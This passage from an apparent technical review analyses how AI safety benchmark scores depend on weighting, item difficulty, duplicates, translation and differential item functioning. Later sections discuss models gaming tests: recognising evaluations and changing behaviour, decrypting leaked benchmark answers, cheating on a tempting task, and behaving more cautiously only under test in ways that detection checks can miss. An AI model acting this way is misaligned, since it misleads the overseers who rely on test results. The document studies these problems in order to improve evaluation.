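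Each type of prompt's share of the score often depends on how many prompts somebody happened to write. If the 5,067 items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed were pooled, OR-Bench-Hard, with 1,318 items, would make up 26% of the score, and Health-ORSC, with 200, would make up 4%. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning and found that GretelAI concentrated on privacy, while WildGuardMix emphasised self-harm.

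### When the weights decide

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives safe rates for several models on eight categories of difficult conversations. The table compares two of the older models.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Lead of GPT-5.2 in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.1% | 95.9% | +3.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7% | 94.7% | +4.0 |
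| Extremism | 100.0% | 98.1% | −1.9 |
| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | −7.1 |
| Self-harm | 83.6% | 93.6% | +10.0 |
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | −7.8 |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | +0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | −1.6 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both average 91.1% when all categories have equal weight. Counting self-harm twice puts GPT-5.2 ahead by 1.1 points, and counting gore twice puts GPT-5.1 ahead by 0.8. The way a developer divides its categories can have the same effect. OpenAI used to test hate and harassment separately, but merged them because they overlapped. If it had kept them separate, and each had results like the merged category's, GPT-5.1 would be 0.8 points ahead.

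Other rankings are harder to overturn. GPT-5.3 Instant averages 90.1% over the same categories and GPT-5.5 Instant 85.7%. The newer model is better only on the two kinds of illicit behaviour, by about 2 points on average, and worse on the other six, by about 6.5. If one model leads by d₁ on one group of categories and the other leads by d₂ on the rest, they draw level when the first group's weight is

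d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

Requests for illicit behaviour would therefore have to make up about 77% of the mix for GPT-5.5 to take the lead. That figure is rough, because OpenAI found that only the differences on gore and sexual content were statistically significant. When one model leads in every category, no choice of category weights can reverse the order.

### Difficulty and selection

When language models are tested on different prompts, a less safe model can score higher than a safer one. Under the Rasch model, a language model with safety θ = 2 responds safely to 50% of items with a difficulty of 2, while one with θ = 1 responds safely to 88% of items with a difficulty of −1. The same problem arises when a developer replaces an old test with a harder one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against directly comparing its results with those in earlier system cards because the datasets,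 policies and graders have changed.

Giving both models the same prompts restores the order, but easy prompts shrink the gap, as in the earlier Rasch table. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between models at θ = 1 and θ = 2, a tester would need about 1,500 prompts per model at a difficulty of −3 but only about 60 at a difficulty of 1.5.

Easy categories therefore have little influence on an average, even when they have half the weight. Suppose model A's safety is 2 for fraud and 1 for weapons, while model B's is 1 for fraud and 2 for weapons. If the fraud prompts have a difficulty of −3 and the weapons prompts 1.5, A averages 69% and B averages 80%. Swapping the two difficulties would reverse the result, even with the same weights and models.

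*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench, reports that its new, harder prompts lowered scores most for models that were already more compliant. A single scale can produce this pattern, because raising every item's difficulty by 0.5 would lower a 95% safe rate to 92% but a 50% safe rate to 38%.

Choosing prompts because a particular model failed on them can rank one model above another that is equally safe. For example, an old and a new model might each fail on 10% of prompts, with unrelated failures, and each might always respond to a given prompt in the same way. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%.

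OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra has some of this bias, because attacker programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that Astra learned the attacks in training, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

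### Duplicates and rewordings

Near-duplicate prompts make one behaviour count several times. Suppose model A fails on 5 of 100 distinct prompts and model B fails on 8, and B handles one of the prompts A fails on safely. If four slightly reworded copies of that prompt were added, and both models treated them like the original, A would have 9 failures and B would still have 8.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that its set of 200 harm queries contains only 162 distinct ones. All the duplicates come from a single source, whose 66 queries about laboratory protocols fall into 28 groups of nearly identical wording. The largest group has 12 members. The 66 queries make up 33% of the full set but only 17% of the distinct ones, so duplication nearly doubles that source's share of the set as well as making the results less precise.

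According to FUSE, an interval that treats all 200 queries as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. The error could be larger. If a model responds in the same way to every query in a group, the plain average is only as precise as one over

200² / Σm² = 40,000 / 486 ≈ 82

independent queries, where m is the size of each group and a query without duplicates is a group of one. The interval would then be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. Counting each group once would raise the effective number from 82 to 162, so in this case a tester would get a more precise result by discarding the duplicates.

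However, rewording a request can reveal failures that the original wording misses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a test of five models on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, including machine back-translations and mixtures of languages. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe response in their original wording got an unsafe one in at least one other form. Repeating the original wording five times at temperature 0 produced no new failures, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the result. The most dangerous kind of rewording varied by model.

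A tester can keep several rewordings of a request without giving that request extra weight by averaging the results within each request, then across requests. Counting a request as failed if any of its wordings fails measures something different, because each extra wording is another chance for the model to fail.

### Why one scale implies one order

The effects of weights, difficulty and duplicates have a common limit. Suppose that every item *i* has a curve Pᵢ(θ) for the chance of a safe response, that this chance never falls as θ rises, and that the same curve applies to every language model. If model A has a higher latent position than model B, then Pᵢ(θ_A) is at least as large as Pᵢ(θ_B) on every item. Now give both models the same items, with any weights wᵢ that aren't negative. The difference between their expected scores is

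Σ wᵢ [Pᵢ(θ_A) − Pᵢ(θ_B)]

No term in this sum is negative, so A's expected score is at least as high as B's. It is higher if some item with a positive weight has a curve that rises between the two positions. Therefore, every shared set of items gives the same expected order, apart from ties.

The proof doesn't depend on the Rasch formula or on equal discriminations. It also covers repeated attempts, because a higher chance of a safe response always means a lower chance of at least one failure in *K* independent attempts. In the earlier example, where two models swapped ranks as the number of attempts grew, one model was less safe on a tenth of the goals and safer on the rest, so no single rising scale could have described both models.

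If the order of the models' expected scores reverses between two shared sets of items, at least one of the three conditions must be false. The models may differ on more than one trait, expected scores on some items may fall as the trait increases because a model can have too much of it, or invariance may fail because an item or its judge works differently for different models. The reversal alone doesn't show which condition is false. A stable order also doesn't prove that there is only one trait, since one model may be ahead on every trait.

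Small tests also produce reversals by chance. With 50 items of difficulty −3, a model at θ = 2 scores below a model at θ = 1 about 13% of the time and ties with it about 38% of the time. Two models at the same position will often swap places from one test to the next. A study of 12 models compares 66 pairs, so a few reversals between models with similar positions are not evidence against a single scale.

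A single rising scale fails most clearly when benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that using separate positions helped most when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark. This improved the AUC by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks.

### Measured reversals

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models on AgentHarm and three other benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a target. The table shows unsafe rates for four of the models.

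| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Across the 11 models with complete results, agreement among the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give an average W of 0.25, so the result shows no sign of agreement. However, InjecAgent could contribute almost nothing to W, because ten of the 11 models had a rate of zero on it.

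The AgentDojo results need checking before anyone relies on them. Li and colleagues calculate the unsafe rate as 1 minus a "security" score. If that score recorded successful attacks, the column would be reversed, and the correct unsafe rates would be 0% for GPT-5.4 and Claude and 60% for Grok. This is only a conjecture from the pattern of the numbers. Reversing the column would raise W from about 0.19 to 0.56, recalculated from the published rates with an allowance for ties. Li and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's main settings rank the models consistently, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the score were reversed.

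One reversal, between Grok and Llama, doesn't depend on AgentDojo. Grok was much safer on InjecAgent, with 95% intervals of 0–10% for Grok and 29–56% for Llama. It was much less safe on ODCV-Bench, with intervals of 56–76% for Grok and 10–26% for Llama. Gaps this large are not due to sampling error, so the two benchmarks can't share a single scale on which a higher position means safer behavior on both, with the same curves for every model.

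Rankings can also reverse between tests with similar aims. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the opposite order from an older benchmark, Safe-Child-LLM. GPT-5.4 reliably refused the direct harmful requests in the older test but often missed the earlier warning signs that CAREBench tests for. Tests of more similar behaviour tend to agree better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm and a set of StrongReject jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge.

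Separate benchmarks usually differ in more than their prompts. When Desai and colleagues used shared concept and shared score format together to predict how strongly benchmarks correlate, format had about twice the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). If two models swap places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, the difference in scoring may therefore be the cause.

Reweighting the prompts inside one benchmark isolates the effect of prompt choice, because the responses and the scoring stay the same. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues did this for four capability benchmarks in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024). They grouped prompts that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then tried several weightings based on the groups. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and some models moved as many as five places in a ranking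 of 14. The studies reviewed here include no comparable experiment on a safety benchmark, though anyone with each model's safety score on each prompt could run one.

### Giving related tests less weight

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) propose an automatic way to limit the influence of duplicates when combining many benchmarks, which they tested on capability rather than safety. In the first step, which they call score equating, they fit a rising curve to each benchmark. The curve gives the expected score at each latent position and puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

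They then compare the benchmarks' written descriptions and give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself. A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1. If a benchmark has four exact copies, its sum is 5, so each of the five gets a weight of 1/5 and together they count as one benchmark.

Lin and Lin tested this on developer-published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks, they added four copies, refitted everything and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. Models moved by a mean of 5.9 places with a plain average of standardised scores, 1.95 with the curves and equal weights, and 0.63 with the similarity weights. The protection was incomplete, since a model still moved 44 places in the worst case.

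Missing scores can undo the benefit of similarity weights. If a developer reports a model's score for the original benchmark but for none of its four copies, that result gets a fifth of the intended weight. When only about a quarter of the possible scores on the copies were available, similarity weights did slightly worse than equal weights, with an average movement of 0.76 places against 0.68. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it had scores on, reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

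The weights barely changed how well the scale predicted rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit. They keep repeated tests from distorting a ranking, but that is not evidence that they give each topic the right importance.

In safety benchmarks, harmful requests about weapons and harmless requests that resemble them would have similar descriptions, so the method might give them the same weight even though they call for opposite responses. The rising curves also imply that models rank in the same order on every benchmark, though Lin and Lin offer an optional correction for models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks.

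### Choosing weights and checking them

When averaging results across categories, a tester can weight each category by its share of the goals in a threat model instead of its share of the benchmark. Ailem and colleagues argue that no distribution is correct for every purpose, because the right one depends on how people will use the model.

Reweighting works badly when an important category has few prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that ten earlier datasets had too many prompts about fraud, hacking and sexual content and too few about self-harm, so its makers wrote a balanced test with ten prompts in each of 44 categories. If self-harm made up half of the requests a product receives, half of the reweighted score would depend on ten prompts. The 440 prompts would then be about as informative as 39 equally weighted prompts.

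Changing the category weights also can't correct for how the developer chose prompts within each category. OpenAI built its eight-category test from conversations that existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Even if we knew how many users ask about self-harm, we couldn't calculate from these results how often a model fails in ordinary conversations about it.

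Resampling shows how much a comparison between two models depends on the particular prompts in a test. The tester draws a new set of prompts at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a procedure with 10,000 draws. The procedure keeps both models' results on a task together and groups repeated attempts at the same task. Near-duplicate prompts should also be kept together, or the interval will be too narrow.

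This interval covers the choice among prompts like those already in the test. It leaves out systematic grading errors, as the Beam report acknowledges, and it treats the benchmark weights as fixed. The Beam team averages the results within each category and then averages the categories, so a benchmark alone in its category counts five times as much as one that shares a category with four others.

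Publishing results by category lets readers apply their own weights. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares Borealis and Gemma 3 models on 36 Norwegian scenarios and shows which groups of scenarios produce the overall lead. The largest Borealis model scored 43.7 and the Gemma model of the same size scored 37.6, each with a standard deviation of about 5 over ten runs. Those deviations reflect only the variation between runs of the same scenarios.

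*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes a measure called Harmony, which is high when a model's performance is spread evenly over the parts of a benchmark. If a model does equally well on every part, its average is the same under any weights. A low value is a warning that the average depends on how the parts are weighted.

Data can show how often users make each kind of request and which prompts duplicate one another, but not how bad one failure is compared with another. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, only two explicitly weight failures by severity. Weighting all failures equally is also a judgement, and in SORRY-Bench it gives animal-related crimes the same importance as self-harm.

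In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.2 is 10 points better than GPT-5.1 on self-harm and 7.8 points worse on gore. If both kinds of request were equally common and nothing else mattered, GPT-5.1 would be the better choice only for someone who considered a gore failure at least 1.28 times as bad as a self-harm failure. Someone who instead judged each model by its worst category would choose GPT-5.1, because its lowest safe rate is 83.6%, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5.2.

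## Whether a prompt tests the same thing in every model

A single safety scale puts two language models in the same order on every shared test only if invariance holds, so that each item has the same curve for both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

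Here X is the score, ξ is the test-taker's true position, g is its group, and F is the distribution of scores. Models at the same position should have the same chance of passing, regardless of who made them.

An item that fails this condition shows differential item functioning. Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning* that testing for it requires comparing test-takers at the same position on the scale. A difference in safe rates alone is not enough. If one developer's models refuse a request 90% of the time and another's 70%, the first developer's models may simply be safer.

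### Two curves for one item

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 for developer A's models. The table shows two ways the item could work differently for developer B's models.

| Position θ | A's models | B's models, if the difficulty is 1 | B's models, if the discrimination is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

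If the item has a higher difficulty for B's models, their odds of a safe response are lower by a factor of 2.72 at every position. This is called uniform differential item functioning. If the item instead has a lower discrimination for B's models, it is easier for the less safe ones and harder for the safer ones, so the differential item functioning is non-uniform.

Faulty items distort the comparison most when they all favour the same group of models. If 20 of 100 items like this one were one unit harder for B's models, a B model at 0 would appear to be at about −0.2. If another 20 were one unit easier for them, the errors would cancel out.

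### Lord's chi-square test

Frederic Lord's test, published in 1980, looks for such items one at a time. The analyst estimates every item's difficulty and discrimination separately in each group. Each set of estimates has its own zero and unit, so the analyst converts the second group's values to the first group's scale, using b* = Ab + B and a* = a/A. The test then asks whether the remaining difference is large compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. Under the Rasch model, where only difficulty can differ, the statistic is

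χ² = (b₁ − b₂*)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors. If an item's difficulty is 0 in one group and 0.8 in the other, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3, χ² is 0.64 / 0.13, or about 4.9. This is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test flags the item. In the two-parameter model, the test compares difficulty and discrimination together, and the threshold is 5.99.

Testing 300 unbiased items at the 5% level would flag about 15 by chance. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which used Lord's test to compare groups of students, therefore corrected for the number of items tested.

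The test also treats A and B as known, although they are estimates too, a weakness Battauz (2017) points out in *On Wald Tests for Differential Item Functioning Detection*. In simulations with the two-parameter model, the test flagged only 2% to 3% of sound items at the 5% level. When the model also allowed for guessing, the test flagged up to 40%. Even the smallest simulated groups had 500 test-takers, far more than the number of language models any developer has released.

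### Sound items and a sound scale

The analyst gets A and B from anchors, here meaning items assumed to work the same way in both groups. The procedure is circular because the analyst needs a common scale to find the faulty items, but needs sound items to set that scale.

Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with five Rasch items. The first three work the same way in two groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst might wrongly pick the fifth item as the anchor.

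| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct anchor | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

The faulty item now looks sound, the three sound items look faulty, and the second group looks 0.8 units better than it is. Both rows predict exactly the same responses, so no amount of data can show which row is correct. The data do show that item 4 is 0.6 units easier relative to item 1 for the second group, but not which of the two items is faulty.

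One approach is to assume that most items are sound and choose the scale that minimizes the total size of the differences. Under the Rasch model, this sets the median difference to zero, which gives the correct answer here. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that several methods for selecting anchors automatically also assume that many items are sound.

For safety tests, the assumption fails in an important case, when all the items share the same fault. Suppose every item is 0.8 units easier for one developer's models for a reason unrelated to safety. The median difference is then 0.8. Because the analysis can only detect items that differ from the rest, it would find no faulty items and would rate those models 0.8 units safer.

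### Safety prompts in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues tested invariance between languages, using the MultiJail responses that supported a single factor. They extended the two-parameter model so that a prompt's difficulty and a model's position could both change with the language:

P = σ(aᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (bᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | the position of model j in English |
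| δⱼL | the change in model j's position in language L |
| aᵢ, bᵢ | the discrimination of prompt i and its difficulty in English |
| γL | the extra difficulty of language L for all prompts |
| τᵢL | the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L |

The last term, τ, measures differential item functioning. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For example, a model at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of responding safely in English to a prompt with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. In Swahili, if δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.5, the chance is 55% when τ is 0 and 31% when τ is 1.

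Zhang and colleagues needed anchor prompts to separate γ from τ. They excluded prompts with safe rates below 5% or above 95%, used Lord's test to compare English with every other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest average χ². For these prompts, they used a prior that kept τ close to zero rather than fixing it at exactly zero. A stricter method, which repeatedly removes faulty items, had left them with no anchors.

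The anchors were chosen before a common scale was fixed, so they were also checked with a different test, based on total scores. This test found less differential functioning in the anchors than in the other candidates, with a median χ² of 20.0 against 51.8. It still flagged an anchor, on average, for non-uniform differences in three of the nine other languages.

They also simulated data in which they knew which prompts were faulty. When half the prompts were faulty and the faults went equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the faults went in the same direction, 60% of the anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. The anchors are therefore reasonable if translation makes some prompts harder and others easier, but not if it mostly shifts them in one direction.

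### Least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, although earlier work had led them to expect models to be less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Grok configurations failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The 22 configurations come from only six base models, so the difference is between a few model families.

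The result doesn't seem to be due to Grok failing to understand Bengali and so giving no harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses for signs of this, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The choice of English as the reference language doesn't explain the result either, since the number of configurations was between 19 and 22 with other reference languages.

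A comparison between developers can depend on the language of the test. The ranking of configurations by θ, their position in English, correlated at 0.81 with the ranking by failure rate across all ten languages, but 43% of configurations moved by at least ten places between the two.

### Mistranslated prompts

Some prompts changed meaning in translation. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm it up. Models gave safe responses to this prompt only 43% of the time, and its τ of 8.2 was one of the largest in the study. Because the prompt was mistranslated, this result is not evidence of poor safety in Bengali.

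Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. Native speakers also judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values involved something that didn't carry over culturally, such as a US Social Security number.

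### Predicting held-out responses

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted responses they hadn't used to fit it. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Held out | Full model | Without τ | Best simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
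| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

For random responses, τ clearly improves the predictions, which is good evidence that prompts work differently in different languages. τ can't help with an unseen language, because nobody yet knows which prompts will be harder in it. The AUC of 0.875 shows that much of what the model learned about prompts and language models still carries over to an unseen language.

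When a whole family of language models was missing, the fitted model did worse than a simple lookup of each prompt's average safe rate in each language, calculated from the other families. The fitted model had no responses from which to estimate the missing family's position, so this is not evidence that the prompts work differently for that family.

### Arithmetic in eleven languages

Capability tests show the same problem. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the 250 arithmetic problems of MGSM in 11 languages. After they adjusted for each language's overall difficulty, 34% to 63% of the tested items, depending on the language, differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, with an average of 48.3%. On Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the range was 21% to 69%.

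These percentages exclude the anchors, which for MGSM were the 63 items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Dhar and colleagues tested the other 187. If all the anchors are sound, the 48.3% of tested items that were flagged make up about 36% of the whole benchmark. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies bias scores, suggests also measuring how large a difference the same procedure finds when the language doesn't change. For MGSM, one could compare two sets of English responses and count the flagged items.

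The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to turn an even chance of passing into 24% or 76%. Zhang and colleagues' median τ was 0.46, which is about 1.25 in log-odds for a prompt with their average discrimination of 2.72. The shifts on safety prompts seem to be similar in size, although a median and a mean aren't strictly comparable. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may handle translated arithmetic more consistently.

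Shifts like these don't necessarily change the ranking of models. Dhar and colleagues used item difficulties from one language to pick half of the MGSM items. In another language, those items ranked new models almost as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.949. A bad translation that makes an item harder for every model is still fair if all the models are tested in that language. It becomes unfair when one model is tested in English and another in Swahili, or when the translation affects one developer's models more than another's.

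### Differences between developers

No published study appears to have tested directly whether some safety prompts are harder for one developer's models than for equally safe models from another developer (differential item functioning). Zhang and colleagues let a model's overall position on the scale vary by language, but they include no term for a prompt that is unusually hard for one developer's models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the same item curves to all 192 models.

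A first test could use Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' released data, which include 36 Qwen models and 19 Mistral models, but it would detect only large differences. Even if all 55 models' positions on the scale exactly matched an item's difficulty, and the item had a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the difference in difficulty would be about 0.57. Lord's test would then flag the item only if the estimated difference were above 1.1 units, and correcting for testing hundreds of items would raise that threshold. Since models from one developer are related, the true uncertainty would be larger.

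One good reason to expect such differences is contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test's content. The prompts of many safety benchmarks are public, so a developer can train a model to refuse them without making it safer on other requests.

A model at θ = 1 would normally pass 50 of 100 test items with a difficulty of 1. If training raises its pass rate to 95% on 40 of the items, it would pass 68 in total and appear to be at 1.75. Comparing the 40 items with the other 60 would reveal the problem. If the developer trained on all 100, the model would pass 95 and appear to be at 3.9, and no item would stand out. Only new prompts could then show that the model is still at 1 on other requests.

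Contamination can also happen during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines a benchmark of hard web searches. The benchmark's answers leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A model without web access, or one less able to identify the test, would face a different task with the same prompt.

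String matching can have a similar effect, since it favours models that refuse in stock phrases. If the same rule scores every item, the advantage spreads across the whole test and becomes part of θ, so Lord's test can't detect it.

Changing the system prompt can move a model further on the scale than the distance between many pairs of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated positions by a median of 1.69 units and by as much as 3.94. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a rise of 1.69 increases the chance of a safe response from 50% to 84%. A published position therefore describes a model with a particular system prompt, and the model may have a different position when a customer uses another prompt.

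A model may also change while keeping its name. Most outsiders reach commercial models through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, and can't see which version they are using. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one such service's results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those two months earlier. They estimated that ordinary variation would account for differences on only 2.0% of items. But across other services, repeated runs differed on a median of 25% of items under the same judge, so the evidence for a change depends on the 2.0% estimate being right for this service.

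### Models that recognize a test

A model can also respond to the same prompt differently in a test than in ordinary use. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more often, which inflated their safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

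Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's agent safety tests with their behaviour in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

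*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also suggests that refusal rates depend on the kind of test a model takes a prompt to be. Models refused about 75% of the time when they treated the prompt as a safety test in their reasoning, and about 45% of the time when they treated it as a capability test. Part of this gap may come from differences between the prompts. When the researchers deleted the sentence that mentioned a safety test and let the model continue, the refusal rate fell by only about one percentage point, although the model brought up a test again in 69% of these cases.

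Comparisons between models depend most on whether the models react differently to being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 could both tell a test from real use when asked, but that Opus showed less awareness than Sonnet when not asked. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Neo Research studied models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

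Developers' own figures also show an increase in evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look safer or less safe than it is.

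A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much one line of a prompt could affect a comparison between models. peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
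| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If not cheating counts as a pass, Fable 5.2 is 0.9 units safer than Fable 5.1 under the Rasch model without the line and 2.7 units safer with it, so adding one sentence triples the difference. These results are very tentative, according to the post, and come from a single task, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

### Response patterns that don't fit

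A model that becomes more cautious on only some items may leave a trace in its responses. It might refuse requests that are usually hard to refuse while failing on ones that nearly every model handles safely. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable such a pattern is, given the model's estimated position. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one called l_z, which starts from the log-likelihood of the responses:

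ℓ = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of passing. The statistic l_z is ℓ minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. A strongly negative value means the pattern of passes and failures is surprising.

Suppose a test has ten easy items and ten hard ones, and a model at θ = 0 has a 90% chance of passing each easy item and a 10% chance of passing each hard one. One model passes nine easy items and one hard item, and another passes seven easy items and three hard ones. Both pass ten items and have the same estimated position, but l_z is 0 for the first model and about −3 for the second.

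Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench items, using their instructions telling models to be as cautious as possible. They applied these instructions to every item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged |
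|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The statistic missed most models that were more cautious everywhere, because their responses looked like those of an ordinary model higher up the scale. Lord's test has the same limitation. A low l_z also isn't enough to identify the cause, since contamination of some items could produce one too.

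Comparing a model's position with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious on every item, and using both methods together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. But the comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. If the model also recognized the earlier test, both estimates will be too high by a similar amount and the comparison will miss the extra caution.

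All of these models followed instructions in a system prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to detect than models that vary their responses strategically, and they did not test models trained to evade detection. A model that had learned to act slightly more cautiously on every item of every test would pass both checks.

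## What it takes to link two tests

Two laboratories that test language models with different prompts produce two scales, each with its own zero and unit. The scales must be linked before anyone can say that a model at 0.5 on one is as safe as a model at 0.5 on the other. Educational testers have worked on this problem for about a century. During the First World War, the US Army used several versions of its Alpha intelligence test, partly to prevent cheating, and needed their scores to be comparable.

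### When scores are interchangeable

Equating, the strictest kind of link, lets a score from either test replace a score from the other for any purpose. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements. The tests must measure the same construct, meaning the trait behind the scores, and testers must give them under the same conditions. Both tests must be highly and equally reliable, so that chance has little effect on either score. The conversion must be symmetric, so that converting a score to the other test's scale and back gives the original score. The last two requirements are equity and population invariance. Kolen and Brennan (2014), in *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, give a similar list.

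Equity comes from Frederic Lord. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, quote his 1977 definition, under which two scores are equated only if it is "a matter of indifference" to every test-taker which test to take. Lord's 1980 book gave this a mathematical form:

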